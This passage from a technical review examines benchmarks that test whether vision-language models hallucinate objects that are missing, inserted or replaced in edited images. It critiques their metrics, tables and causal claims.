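- Two objects usually go together, such as a keyboard and a mouse.
- A thing normally has a certain part, such as the engines of an aeroplane.

*MissingBench-Verified* argues that missing parts are a harder test than missing objects, because photographs rarely show things without their usual parts. Many photographs show a bathroom without a toothbrush, because the toothbrush is in a cupboard or outside the frame, so a model can accept an empty toothbrush holder as ordinary. Hardly any photographs show an airliner without engines.

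The three kinds overlap. Wheels are parts of a skateboard, but a dataset can also label them as separate objects. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats "wheels on skateboard" as a pair of objects that often appear together. COCO labels skateboards but not wheels, so counts from COCO can't show how strong this expectation is.

Parts also make the wording of the question matter. Someone looking at a skateboard from above can correctly say that it has wheels without seeing any, so "Does the skateboard have wheels?" and "Are any wheels visible?" have different answers. A model that confuses the two questions will seem to hallucinate. This is less of a problem with toothbrushes, because a picture of a bathroom doesn't establish that the bathroom contains a toothbrush.

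### Objects that suit the scene

HalluScope, the benchmark in *When Prompts Override Vision*, scores how well an absent object suits everything else in an unedited photograph. The score uses pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

PMI is the log of P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)), where P(a, b) is the share of photographs that contain both objects. This ratio was 3.2 for keyboards and monitors. HalluScope adds up the PMI between the absent object and each present one, counting negative values as zero. In the invented example of a desk with a monitor, a mouse and a cup, the keyboard scores log 3.2 for the monitor, log 3.3 for the mouse and 0 for the cup, or about 2.4 in total. The chair scores 1.1 and the person 0.1. POPE's adversarial version would include questions about all three absent objects, but HalluScope selects only the keyboard.

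Each photograph comes with four questions. For a baseball game with no cap in view, the first three are about a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but likely). The fourth, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", is worded as if the cap were there. This table shows how often five models answered correctly on the 3,000 photographs that use COCO's object labels.

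| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Likely absent object | Question that assumes the likely object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

InternVL3.5-8B wrongly reported 6% of the unrelated objects and 35% of the likely ones. The researchers attribute the increase to learned co-occurrence, but the two groups also differ in other ways, as POPE's absent objects do.

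The last two columns are easier to compare because they concern the same missing object in the same photograph. When asked directly, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered that the likely object was absent 54.6% of the time, but when the question assumed the object was present, it rejected that assumption only 6.3% of the time. In at least 48% of cases, it therefore answered the direct question correctly but accepted the false assumption in the loaded one. HalluScope thus separates the effect of a question's assumption from the effect of the scene, although the loaded question also calls for a free answer instead of a yes or no.

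Qwen2-VL-7B's lead on likely objects is doubtful because the test excluded some of its potential errors. The researchers used a detector to confirm that an object was absent. When the detector was unsure, they used Qwen2-VL-7B to check and discarded candidates that it reported as present.

### Hiding the typical object

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, edited COCO photographs to study what they call scene-conditioned hallucination, in which a model mentions an object that suits the scene after the object has gone. Their procedure has three steps:

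1. A detector finds all objects of one type, and a program masks them. The two steps repeat until the detector finds none.
2. A model writes ten detailed descriptions of the masked image.
3. The image qualifies for that model if at least five of the ten descriptions mention the hidden object.

The researchers repeated this with several LLaVA and Qwen models and kept the images that qualified for all of them. The resulting benchmark, MOH (Masked-Object-Hallucination), has about 800 images. It measures how often a model mentions the hidden object in a description and how often it answers yes to a question such as "Is there any visible boat in the image?"

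| Model | Yes to the direct question | Mentioned in a description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 4.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6% | 47.0% |

The researchers kept only images that had already caused the error, so these rates do not estimate how often models invent objects in general. They selected the images using descriptions rather than direct questions, which also widens the gap between the columns. Even so, the Qwen results show that a model can mention an object in a description and usually deny that it is there when asked. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors build up as a description gets longer, which fits the earlier finding that a model's own words affect what it writes next.

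The benchmark's most common hidden objects include boats at the waterfront, trains on railways and sinks in bathrooms. Scene expectations would produce this pattern, but COCO's waterfront photographs probably also have more boats to hide than anything else. A fair comparison would require knowing how many masked images the researchers started with for each type of object.

Another weakness is that the masks, like the black patches Lan and colleagues used, leave a visible gap, so a description that mentions a boat in a harbour could be a reasonable guess. The direct question rules out such guesses because it is about visible objects.

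Yang and colleagues also trained models on masked images to prefer sentences that leave out the hidden object. After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the hidden object in 18.8% of descriptions, down from 68.6%. When they masked objects at random, instead of choosing ones that the model tended to invent, the rate fell only to 37.2%. Over 60% of the improvement therefore did not depend on targeting the model's expectations.

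### One object from a familiar pair

In a ReactBench task called Relational Erasure, Zhou and colleagues removed one of two objects that often appear together. Their photographs came from Visual Genome, a dataset that labels objects and the relations between them. A pair qualified if it met two conditions:

C(A and B) ≥ 50 and max[P(A | B), P(B | A)] ≥ 0.2

C is the number of times the two objects appear together, and P(A | B) is the share of images with B that also contain A.

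Some expectations that meet these conditions are weak. At the 20% limit, four out of five images with one object lack the other. The rule also ignores how common each object is overall. In the invented desk counts, a person appears in 57% of photographs with a cup, which easily qualifies, but also in 50% of all photographs, so a cup makes a person only slightly more likely.

The strength of an expectation also depends on its direction. Nearly all of COCO's photographs of skis include a person, but few of its photographs of people include skis. If a photograph shows both, removing the person goes against a strong expectation, while removing the skis goes against a weak one. The rule accepts the pair in both cases.

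An image editor made the changes, and people rejected about 60% of the edited images across the benchmark's three editing tasks. Relational Erasure has 1,595 edited images with 12 questions each, or 19,140 questions in all. Qwen3.5-27B answered 48.0% correctly, and 46.4% when told to reason step by step. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5% correctly, and 58.9% with the step-by-step instruction.

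Those totals combine questions that test several abilities. Only two of the 12 questions directly ask whether the object is there, and one of those first reminds the model that the object is common in such a setting. The others ask for descriptions, assume that the object is there or offer absurd alternatives. This table shows how often two models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, got each kind of question wrong in Zhou and colleagues' example of a hot dog without mustard.

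| Kind of question | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Is there mustard on the bun? | 26.4% | 13.6% |
| Describe what is on the bun | 67.0% | 60.2% |
| The same request, after a reminder that mustard is common on hot dogs | 58.7% | 46.0% |
| What is the texture of the mustard? | 92.0% | 61.6% |
| The same question, with "There is no mustard" as one of four options | 18.5% | 13.6% |
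| Is there mustard or a bicycle on the bun? | 91.1% | 67.0% |

The first row covers one of the two versions of the direct question. On the other version, the models were wrong 42.2% and 18.3% of the time.

The two texture questions both assume that there is mustard, and they use the same images. Qwen3.5-27B's error rate falls from 92.0% to 18.5% when one of the options is that the mustard doesn't exist. Much of the original failure therefore comes from accepting the question's premise, rather than from a strong expectation that hot dogs have mustard. The question about mustard or a bicycle similarly pushes the model towards one of two wrong answers.

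The correct answer to each of the 12 questions also amounts to saying the object isn't there. Scores on the original photographs would expose a bias towards denial, but Zhou and colleagues don't report them.

Some of the detailed results look unreliable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rates without step-by-step reasoning are about 1.2 times those of the 72B version on every question, and InternVL2.5-26B's are about 1.07 times InternVL3-8B's. Separate tests would be very unlikely to produce such constant ratios. Among the other seven models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, it raised accuracy for four and lowered it for three.

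With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B's overall error rate changed little, but its error rate on the first version of the direct question rose from 26.4% to 40.8%, and its error rate on the open texture question fell from 92.0% to 70.4%. Reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to report the missing object but less likely to accept a false assumption.

### Reading causes from the reasoning

Zhou and colleagues then looked for causes in the reasoning that came before wrong answers. A language model sorted these cases into three groups, leaving 5.1% unclassified:

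- Part-whole completion (26.9%) is the invention of a missing part, such as the wheels of a skateboard.
- Activity-entity completion (33.2%) is the invention of something that an activity usually involves. In one example, a model reported a ball in the empty glove of a boy playing baseball.
- Scene-object association (34.8%) is the invention of something typical of the setting, such as a laptop in an office.

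Zhou and colleagues conclude that activities and scenes have stronger effects than parts, but the figures are shares of the errors, not error rates. If only a quarter of the edits removed a part, a quarter of the errors would involve parts even if all three expectations were equally strong.

The labels also depend on the model being tested. Part-whole completion accounts for 44% of Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking's errors but only 6% of LLaVA-OneVision's, although both answered questions about the same images. Either the models fail in different ways or their writing styles affect how the classifier labels their errors.

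A more basic problem is that the classifier's instructions state that co-occurrence caused the error, so the classifier only has to choose which type. The low share of unclassified cases is therefore not evidence that co-occurrence explains nearly all the errors. If a model mistook a shadow for a wheel, the classifier would probably still label the error as part-whole completion.

### Missing parts

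*MissingBench-Verified*, from July 2026, tests the strongest of the three expectations on newer models. The researchers chose 118 photographs by hand and removed an expected part from each, using Nano Banana 2, an image-editing model, for most and an eraser tool for the rest. They then checked every result.

Ten models wrote out their reasoning and then rated the part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original photographs, each model gave one of the two "visible" ratings, both counted as correct, at least 93% of the time. A model that relied only on the expectation that aeroplanes have engines would also score well on these photographs.

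This table shows the models' answers for the edited images. The last two columns give the share of correct answers when the researchers added a made-up report that an object detector had not found the part. They added the report either before the model's first answer or after it, and then had the model answer again in the second case.

| Model | Clearly visible | Hard to see | Not visible (correct) | Correct, report before | Correct, report after |
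|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.1% | 2.5% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 16.9% | 58.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.2% | 9.3% | 58.5% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 46.6% | 0.8% | 52.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.3% | 24.6% | 49.2% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
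| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 29.7% | 22.0% | 48.3% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |

The middle option changes the ranking, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest correct answers but also said "clearly visible" least often. It answered "hard to see" 39.8% of the time. Those answers are wrong, but they express more doubt than the "clearly visible" answers that Qwen 3.5 Flash gave 51.7% of the time. A yes-or-no question would have forced Claude to choose yes or no in those cases, and its score would have depended on which it chose.

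With only 118 images, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude is too large to be due to chance, but the models in the middle are too close to rank reliably. The margin also doesn't account for how the images were chosen. The researchers picked them by hand to show that the failure exists, so the results don't measure how common it is.

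On average, the detector's report raised the share of correct answers from 56% to 66% when it came first and to 64% when it came second. The researchers think that the models' expectations often outweigh the report. However, real detectors often miss parts. OWLv2, which the researchers also tested, found the part in only 47% of the original photographs at its default setting, so a report of "not found" is weak evidence that a part is missing. The researchers added the report only to edited images. To tell whether a model uses such reports sensibly, they would also need to include false reports of "not found" for parts that are present.

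Three models could also crop images and adjust their brightness and contrast. With these tools, Gemini 3 Flash's share of correct answers rose from 70.3% to 75.2%, Qwen 3.5 Flash's rose from 47.5% to 51.7%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus's did not change. In one case, a model cropped an image to an aeroplane's tail. The crop clearly showed that the horizontal stabilizer was missing, but the model concluded that it had cropped the stabilizer out.

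More reasoning did not help GPT-5.2 either. It was right 65.3% of the time with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting. The difference between settings was not statistically significant (p = 0.174), although a drop of that size is hard to detect with 118 images. The share of answers that wrongly said "clearly visible" fell from 26.3% to 20.3%, while the share that wrongly said "hard to see" rose from 8.5% to 22.0%, so extra reasoning mostly made the model less definite.

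Poor perception could also explain some of these errors. When the researchers lowered OWLv2's threshold until it found the part in 80.5% of the originals, it also reported the part in 58.5% of the edited images. In one picture, it mistook the hole of a drinking fountain's spout for the missing drain hole. A language model's expectations can't explain a detector's errors, so some of the parts must be hard to tell from their surroundings.

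### Whether the models can recognize the change

A related test adds a part instead of removing one. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five models "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about ordinary animals and about altered ones, such as a puma with five legs. All five models were right about every original, but their average accuracy on the altered images was 25.11%. The extra leg is visible, so hidden parts can't explain the errors. A tendency to answer yes could explain them, since yes was correct for all the originals and wrong for all the altered images.

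*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors occur because models can't recognize the change. The prompts included worked examples, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5", and then asked about a different animal. Examples can't improve a model's vision, so more accurate answers would suggest that it could already count the legs but relied on what it had learned about the animal in training.

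Across five tasks, including leg counts, animal colours and the shapes of traffic signs, 16 examples raised Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy from 44.1% to 74.5%. For the largest model tested, Qwen3-VL 235B, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on images that went against expectations but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts on both.

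The examples may also have biased the models towards unusual answers. In the counting task, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on normal ones. The loss is much smaller than the gain, so this bias explains little of the gain. The smaller models improved less. The study is good evidence that expectations sometimes override what large models can detect, but weaker evidence that this happens when a whole object disappears, because none of the tasks involved identifying a missing object.

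### Do stronger expectations produce more false reports?

At first sight, the results for related Qwen models seem to fit.

| What is missing | Question | Model | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical object of a scene (MOH) | Is it visible? | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6% |
| One of a pair (ReactBench) | Is it there? | Qwen3.5-27B | 26.4% or 42.2% |
| Part of an object (MissingBench-Verified) | Clearly visible, hard to see or not visible? | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 51.7% |
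| Typical object of a scene (MOH) | Describe the image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.0% |
| One of a pair (ReactBench) | What is its texture? | Qwen3.5-27B | 92.0% |

In the first three rows, the rate rises from scenes to pairs to parts. But the models, images and questions all change from row to row, and the last two rows show how much the question alone can change the rate. Asking for a description raises the rate for scenes nearly to the rate for parts, and asking a loaded question about pairs produces a higher rate than either.

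MissingBench-Verified allows a closer comparison because it also tests three of its models on RH-Bench, an earlier hallucination benchmark whose images break weaker associations, such as a juice stall without cups. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.8% on RH-Bench and 75.4% on missing parts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.0% and 70.3%, and Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 75.6% and 47.5%. The models are the same, but the questions and images differ, and MissingBench-Verified chose its images to be difficult. The missing parts are also often small, and many resemble what remains around them.

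ReactBench reports one result in the opposite direction. Reminding models that mustard is common on hot dogs reduced errors when they described the bun, even though the reminder should, if anything, strengthen the expectation. Errors fell for all seven models with plausible figures, from an average of 72% to 62%. The reminder may hint that the mustard matters, or prompt the model to check for it. Either way, an expectation stated in the question has a different effect from one learned in training.

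Even so, expectations probably matter. All five models in HalluScope hallucinated likely objects more often than unrelated ones, and worked examples helped Qwen3-VL 235B mainly where an image contradicted what it had learned. Neither result shows that errors rise steadily with the strength of an expectation. To test that, researchers would have to erase the same kind of object, at a similar size, from settings where it is more and less expected, and ask the same question each time. For example, they could erase keyboards beside monitors and keyboards beside cups, then compare the error rates. None of these studies made this kind of comparison.

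## Inserting and replacing objects

Erasing a keyboard from a desk leaves a scene in which a keyboard would be likely. Inserting an object can create the opposite conflict, where the object is clearly visible but unlikely in that scene. For example, if an editor adds a keyboard to a photograph of a bathroom sink, a model that relies on co-occurrence may deny that the keyboard is there (a miss), because keyboards seldom appear in bathrooms. It may also report a mouse (an object hallucination), because mice usually appear with keyboards.

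Each error needs its own question, and each has its own alternative explanations.

| Question | Correct answer before and after the insertion | Error | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a keyboard? | No, then yes | No both times | The model seldom says yes, or the keyboard is too small or badly drawn to recognize |
| Is there a mouse? | No both times | No, then yes | The model mistakes part of the inserted keyboard for a mouse |

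A model that always answers yes would answer the keyboard question correctly after the edit and the mouse question incorrectly both before and after it. Only a change from no to yes on the mouse question suggests that the keyboard caused the model to hallucinate a mouse.

### Pasting an elephant into a living room

Several years before BEAF, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of some COCO photographs, pasted them into others and ran object detectors on the results. One detector often missed an elephant pasted into a living room, and in one position labelled it a chair. Its detections of some objects already in the room changed too. It missed a cup and a book, and labelled a chair as a couch.

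The researchers then moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. In 20.6% of positions, the boxes around the original objects overlapped their earlier boxes by less than half on average. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered an original object, and the figure fell to 4.5% for positions where it covered none.

In one of Rosenfeld and colleagues' images, a detector reported a person near a pasted keyboard, which may be a co-occurrence hallucination. But they suspect that most of the errors have a simpler cause, because a detector's representation of one region also contains information from nearby pixels. For example, one detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. The label changed to "cat" when they blanked out everything except the cat, and to "dog" when they filled the area outside the cat's box with random noise. Background can therefore change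 a label even when it contains no objects. Pasting a second copy of an object into the same photograph also caused errors, so an unfamiliar combination of objects wasn't necessary.

### How AutoHallusion chooses its edits

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOHALLUSION*, used insertion to test vision-language models. Their program finds out what a model expects in a scene, then edits the picture to contradict it:

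1. The model lists the contents of a scene such as an office, and the image generator DALL-E 3 draws it. A second set of tests uses 126 COCO photographs instead.
2. A detector finds the objects in the picture. The program names them to the model in text, without the image, and asks about other objects that might be there.
3. The program inserts or removes an object, depending on the answers.
4. It asks the model whether certain objects are in the edited image and where they are. Some questions begin with extra text, such as the model's own caption.
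5. GPT-4V compares the answers with the correct ones and looks for contradictions among them.

There are three kinds of edit. Abnormal insertion adds an object that the model rates as unlikely in the scene, such as a cooking pot in an office, and tests whether the model misses it. Paired insertion adds one of two objects that usually appear together, such as a coffee maker, and tests whether the model wrongly reports the other, such as coffee beans. Correlated removal erases an object that the rest of the scene makes likely, such as the ball in ROHE's tennis scene.

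To choose the object q, the program uses d(c, q), the distance between the model's text-only answer about q, given an object c from the scene, and the correct answer:

- Abnormal insertion: q* = argmax_q Σ_c d(c, q)
- Paired insertion: q* = argmin_q min_c d(c, q)
- Correlated removal: q* = argmin_q Σ_c d(c, q)

The two sums include every object in the scene, while the paired rule requires only one strong link. Suppose d for a keyboard is 0.1 given a monitor and 0.9 given a cup, and d for a lamp is 0.4 given either. The paired rule selects the keyboard because of its link to the monitor. The removal rule selects the lamp because its total is lower (0.8, compared with 1.0).

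The program bases its images on each model's own expectations, so each model gets different images. Wu and colleagues also tested every model on the images made for GPT-4V. With these images, the share of abnormal insertions that led to a wrong answer about an object's presence fell from 87.4% to 70.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 75.5% to 66.5% for Gemini Pro Vision, but stayed at about 82% for Claude 3. Some models seem to make more errors when an image contradicts their own expectations, although the scenes also differed between the two sets.

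### Why 97.7% is not an error rate

The program's reported success rate is 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on COCO photographs. The program counts a success whenever a model gives at least one wrong answer about an edited image, or two answers that conflict, so asking more questions makes a success more likely. If a model had an independent 30% chance of error on each question, it would make at least one error in 83% of cases with five questions and 97% of cases with ten. Wu and colleagues report that the program needed an average of about 2.5 questions to cause an error, which would correspond to an error rate of roughly 40% per question.

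They count contradictions because an edit can fail, which makes the supposed correct answer unreliable. If a model says both that an object is present and that it is absent, one answer must be wrong whatever the image shows. In one example, GPT-4V said that no smartphone was visible in a picture. When the question began by mentioning a person in the image, GPT-4V reported a smartphone in the person's hand. The image was the same both times, so the change in the question triggered what looks like a co-occurrence hallucination.

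This table separates wrong answers from contradictions for questions about whether a generated scene contains an object. Each number is a share of edited images, not of questions.

| Model | Abnormal insertion, wrong | Abnormal insertion, contradictory | Removal, wrong | Removal, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 62.0% | 88.5% | 68.5% | 46.0% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 75.5% | 68.0% | 77.0% | 70.5% |
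| Claude 3 | 81.5% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.4% | 95.6% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89.8% | 97.7% | 72.7% | 63.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that insertions mislead models more than removals do. If only wrong answers count, that is true of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, but the other three models did worse on removals.

Some of the contradictions can't be errors. If one answer is yes and another is no, one of them is wrong, so contradictions should never be more common than wrong answers. Yet GPT-4V contradicted itself on 88.5% of the abnormal insertions and was wrong on only 62.0%. This is probably because the program also compares each answer with the model's caption of the whole image, and a caption can leave out the cooking pot without being inconsistent with an answer that there is one.

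Inserting a coffee maker is meant to make models hallucinate coffee beans, but the results provide less evidence about this kind of error. In the tables for paired insertion, the questions about presence appear to concern the inserted object, and there is no separate rate for its absent partner, so we can't tell how often models hallucinated it.

Wu and colleagues checked the images by hand, built a fixed benchmark from them, and measured the share of questions each model answered correctly. GPT-4V scored 66.0%, Gemini Pro Vision 51.4%, MiniGPT-4 51.0%, LLaVA-1.5 44.5% and Claude 3 37.1%. Accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary pictures, because the program designed these images to mislead models. The models are also several generations old.

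### Whether the object fits, and how large it is

Wu and colleagues also varied how well the inserted object suited the scene. They tested GPT-4V on 200 generated scenes for each row of this table.

| Inserted object | Wrong about presence | Wrong about position | Contradictory about presence | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 62.0% | 71.2% | 88.5% | 96.0% |
| Random | 50.5% | 74.9% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
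| Fitting | 27.5% | 70.9% | 85.5% | 93.0% |

Only the first column changes much. The last column, which gives the same kind of figure as the 97.7%, stays at 93% even when the object suits the scene, so a high success rate is not evidence that the model's expectations caused its errors.

The fall from 62.0% to 27.5% is better evidence that expectations matter, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4V was better at recognizing objects that fit the scene. If the model misses a cup on an office desk, it may still correctly answer yes because offices usually have cups, whereas it would have no such reason to answer yes if it missed a cooking pot.

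Size had about as large an effect. The images were 1,024 pixels square. GPT-4V was wrong about whether an abnormal object was present in 78.5% of cases when the object measured 100 by 100 pixels (1% of the image), 62.0% at 200, 54.0% at 300 and 43.5% at 400 (15% of the image). Wu and colleagues attribute this effect to the vision encoder rather than to expectations, and chose 200 pixels for their main tests as a compromise. The 62.0% error rate at that size must therefore include some objects that GPT-4V would have missed in any scene.

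The same mixture appears in unedited photographs. In ORIC, which tests models on unexpected objects in COCO images, Li, Ling and colleagues found that GPT-5 missed 32% of the small objects and 16% of the large ones. In one office picture, the model found the mouse but missed a prominent train.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used cropping in *DO-Bench* to test whether a model can recognize an unusual object at all. They generated 124 scenes, each containing such an object, and asked the model about it in the full picture and in two crops, one with the object's immediate neighbours and one with the object alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B still missed the object in about 32% of the crops and the 13B version in about 22%, and the wider scene can't have caused those misses. When a crop does help, the reason is less clear, because cropping both removes the surroundings and enlarges the object.

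### Naming objects that do not belong

Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, varied the object's fit with the scene in smaller steps. They started with COCO photographs that contain no people or animals, erased one object from each, and inpainted another of similar real-life size. A program rated how closely the new object's name related to the type of scene. They then marked the region and asked six models to name the object in it, so a tendency to say yes or no could not affect the answers.

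| Object in the marked region | Named correctly |
|---|---|
| Original object | About 80% |
| New object of the same type | About 80% |
| Different type, closely related to the scene | About 50% |
| Different type, moderately related | About 40% |
| Different type, unrelated | About 40% |

Among replacements of a different type, whether the object suited the scene made a difference of about 10 points. Changing the type of object caused a larger drop, from 80% to 50%, even when the new object suited the scene. A laptop may be easier to name than its replacement because the replacements came from a much longer list of objects than COCO's.

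Adding random noise to the pictures gave clearer evidence that models rely on context. With moderate noise over the object, models still named about half of the original objects correctly but almost none of the objects of a different type. They were probably guessing what the scene usually contains, which works only if the usual object is there. When the noise covered the surroundings instead, models named unrelated objects correctly more often as the noise got stronger.

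Merlo and colleagues found the same effect of fit in VISIONS, a set of photographs of rooms in which people had physically placed objects. Inpainting therefore can't account for all of the effect.

### Inserting an object that belongs

Image editing can also add objects that are likely to appear in a scene. In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 which objects would probably appear in a COCO scene but were missing from its description, then used FLUX, an image generator, to add them. They say this breaks real-world co-occurrence patterns, but they asked GPT-5 for the objects most likely to be there.

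Inserting an object can still be useful as a removal test in reverse. Suppose a photograph shows a monitor but no keyboard, and an editor adds a keyboard. A model that relies on the surroundings will report a keyboard in both pictures, as it would in a removal test. But here the picture without the keyboard is an unedited photograph, so traces of an erased object can't explain the model's mistake.

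Training can reduce false reports much more than it reduces misses. Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions like those in ORIC. The model's false reports of likely objects fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, but its misses of unexpected objects fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%.

### Replacing an object with an unlikely one

A replacement combines a removal and an insertion. Xu and colleagues used replacements for Causal-HalBench, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. They made the images in four steps:

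1. They selected a target object in a COCO photograph, along with a context object that often appears with it.
2. They listed the types of object that least often appear with the context object. The model Gemini chose the one that would be most suitable to draw in the target's place.
3. Gemini described the new scene, and FLUX used this description to fill a widened mask over the target.
4. People discarded poor results, which left 1,387 edited versions of 757 photographs.

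For *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, an older inpainting model, to replace objects in 97,722 COCO images. They found that stronger models, including FLUX, tend to be worse at drawing objects that don't belong in a scene. The images kept in Causal-HalBench may therefore contain the less surprising replacements.

Suppose a desk has a monitor and a keyboard but no mouse, and FLUX replaces the keyboard with a pizza. Causal-HalBench would test a vision-language model with questions about this scene.

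| Question | Kind of object | Correct answer before | Correct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a monitor? | Context object | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a mouse? | Absent companion of the keyboard | No | No |
| Is there a pizza? | Inserted object | Not asked | Yes |

The mouse is associated with the removed keyboard, not with the pizza. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model stops hallucinating a mouse once the keyboard is gone, but not whether the pizza leads it to hallucinate a fork.

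### The causal graph and the three metrics

Xu and colleagues base their metrics on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. X is the image, Q the question and Y the model's answer. C is what they call co-occurrence bias, meaning both the patterns in the training images and the model's tendency to follow them. The graph has four arrows:

- X → Y and Q → Y, because the answer depends on the image and the question.
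- C → X, because ordinary images contain the usual combinations of objects.
- C → Y, because the model has learned to expect those combinations.

C affects both the image and the answer, which makes it a confounder. It connects the two by a second route, X ← C → Y, that doesn't depend on whether the object in question is there. To block this route, the tester sets the image by hand, written do(X = x_cf), where x_cf is the edited image. This removes the arrow from C to X. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average causal effect is

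ACE = E[Y | do(X = X_cf), Q] − E[Y | X, Q]

E is an average, so this is the accuracy on edited images minus the accuracy on the originals. Two of the benchmark's three metrics, CAC and AAC, measure this change for different questions. CHR involves no comparison with the original image. It is based only on the accuracy on edited images, E[Y | do(X = X_cf), Q], which Xu and colleagues call direct causal strength:

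- Contextual object accuracy change: CAC = Acc(X, Q_c) − Acc(X_cf, Q_c)
- Absent object accuracy change: AAC = Acc(X_cf, Q_a) − Acc(X, Q_a)
- Counterfactual object hallucination rate: CHR = 1 − Acc(X_cf, Q_cf)

The questions Q_c, Q_a and Q_cf are about the context object, the absent companions and the inserted object, respectively. CAC is high if removing the keyboard makes a model recognize the monitor less often, and AAC is high if it makes the model report the mouse less often. CHR is the share of inserted objects whose presence the model denies.

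This table converts the reported accuracies into error rates. The difference between the two columns for context objects is CAC.

| Model | Context objects missed, before | After | Absent companions reported, before | After | AAC, in points | Inserted objects missed (CHR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0% | 14.4% | 24.8% | 14.6% | 10.2 | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1% | 13.9% | 27.6% | 20.5% | 7.1 | 29.3% |
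| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 10.2% | 13.4% | 21.9% | 19.1% | 2.8 | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 1.5 | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 9.1% | 13.6% | 18.9% | 17.8% | 1.1 | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 31.8% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.5 | 27.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 18.2% | 22.1% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 0.3 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1% | 26.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% | 0.3 | 21.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 17.2% | 20.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.2 | 14.4% |

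False reports of absent companions fell by 10.2 points for Kimi-VL, about two fifths of its original rate, and by 7.1 points for InternVL2.5, but by less than 3 points for the other seven models. Some models had little room to change. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, initially reported only 2.4% of the absent companions, so its AAC could not have been higher than 2.4. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 1.5 Pro had more room but still barely changed. Each set of images had 2,774 questions about absent companions, so changes of half a point or less could easily be due to chance.

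Every model missed more context objects after the edit, with increases of 1.8 to 8.1 points. The loss of an object that usually appears with them could explain this, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inpainting can also damage the context objects themselves.

### What the metrics miss

Despite its name, the "hallucination rate" for inserted objects measures how often a model answers no when asked whether an inserted object is present, so a model that always answered yes would score a perfect 0%.

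Qwen2.5-VL's rate of 27.3% is one of the two highest, and Xu and colleagues take it as a sign that newer models can be more susceptible to co-occurrence than older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT. But Qwen2.5-VL also missed 30.0% of the context objects in the original photographs, where nothing was out of place, so it did slightly better on the inserted objects. It also had the smallest CAC of the nine models and one of the smaller AACs. These results suggest that it is generally reluctant to answer yes, and they are poor evidence that it relies on co-occurrence more than LLaVA-NeXT does.

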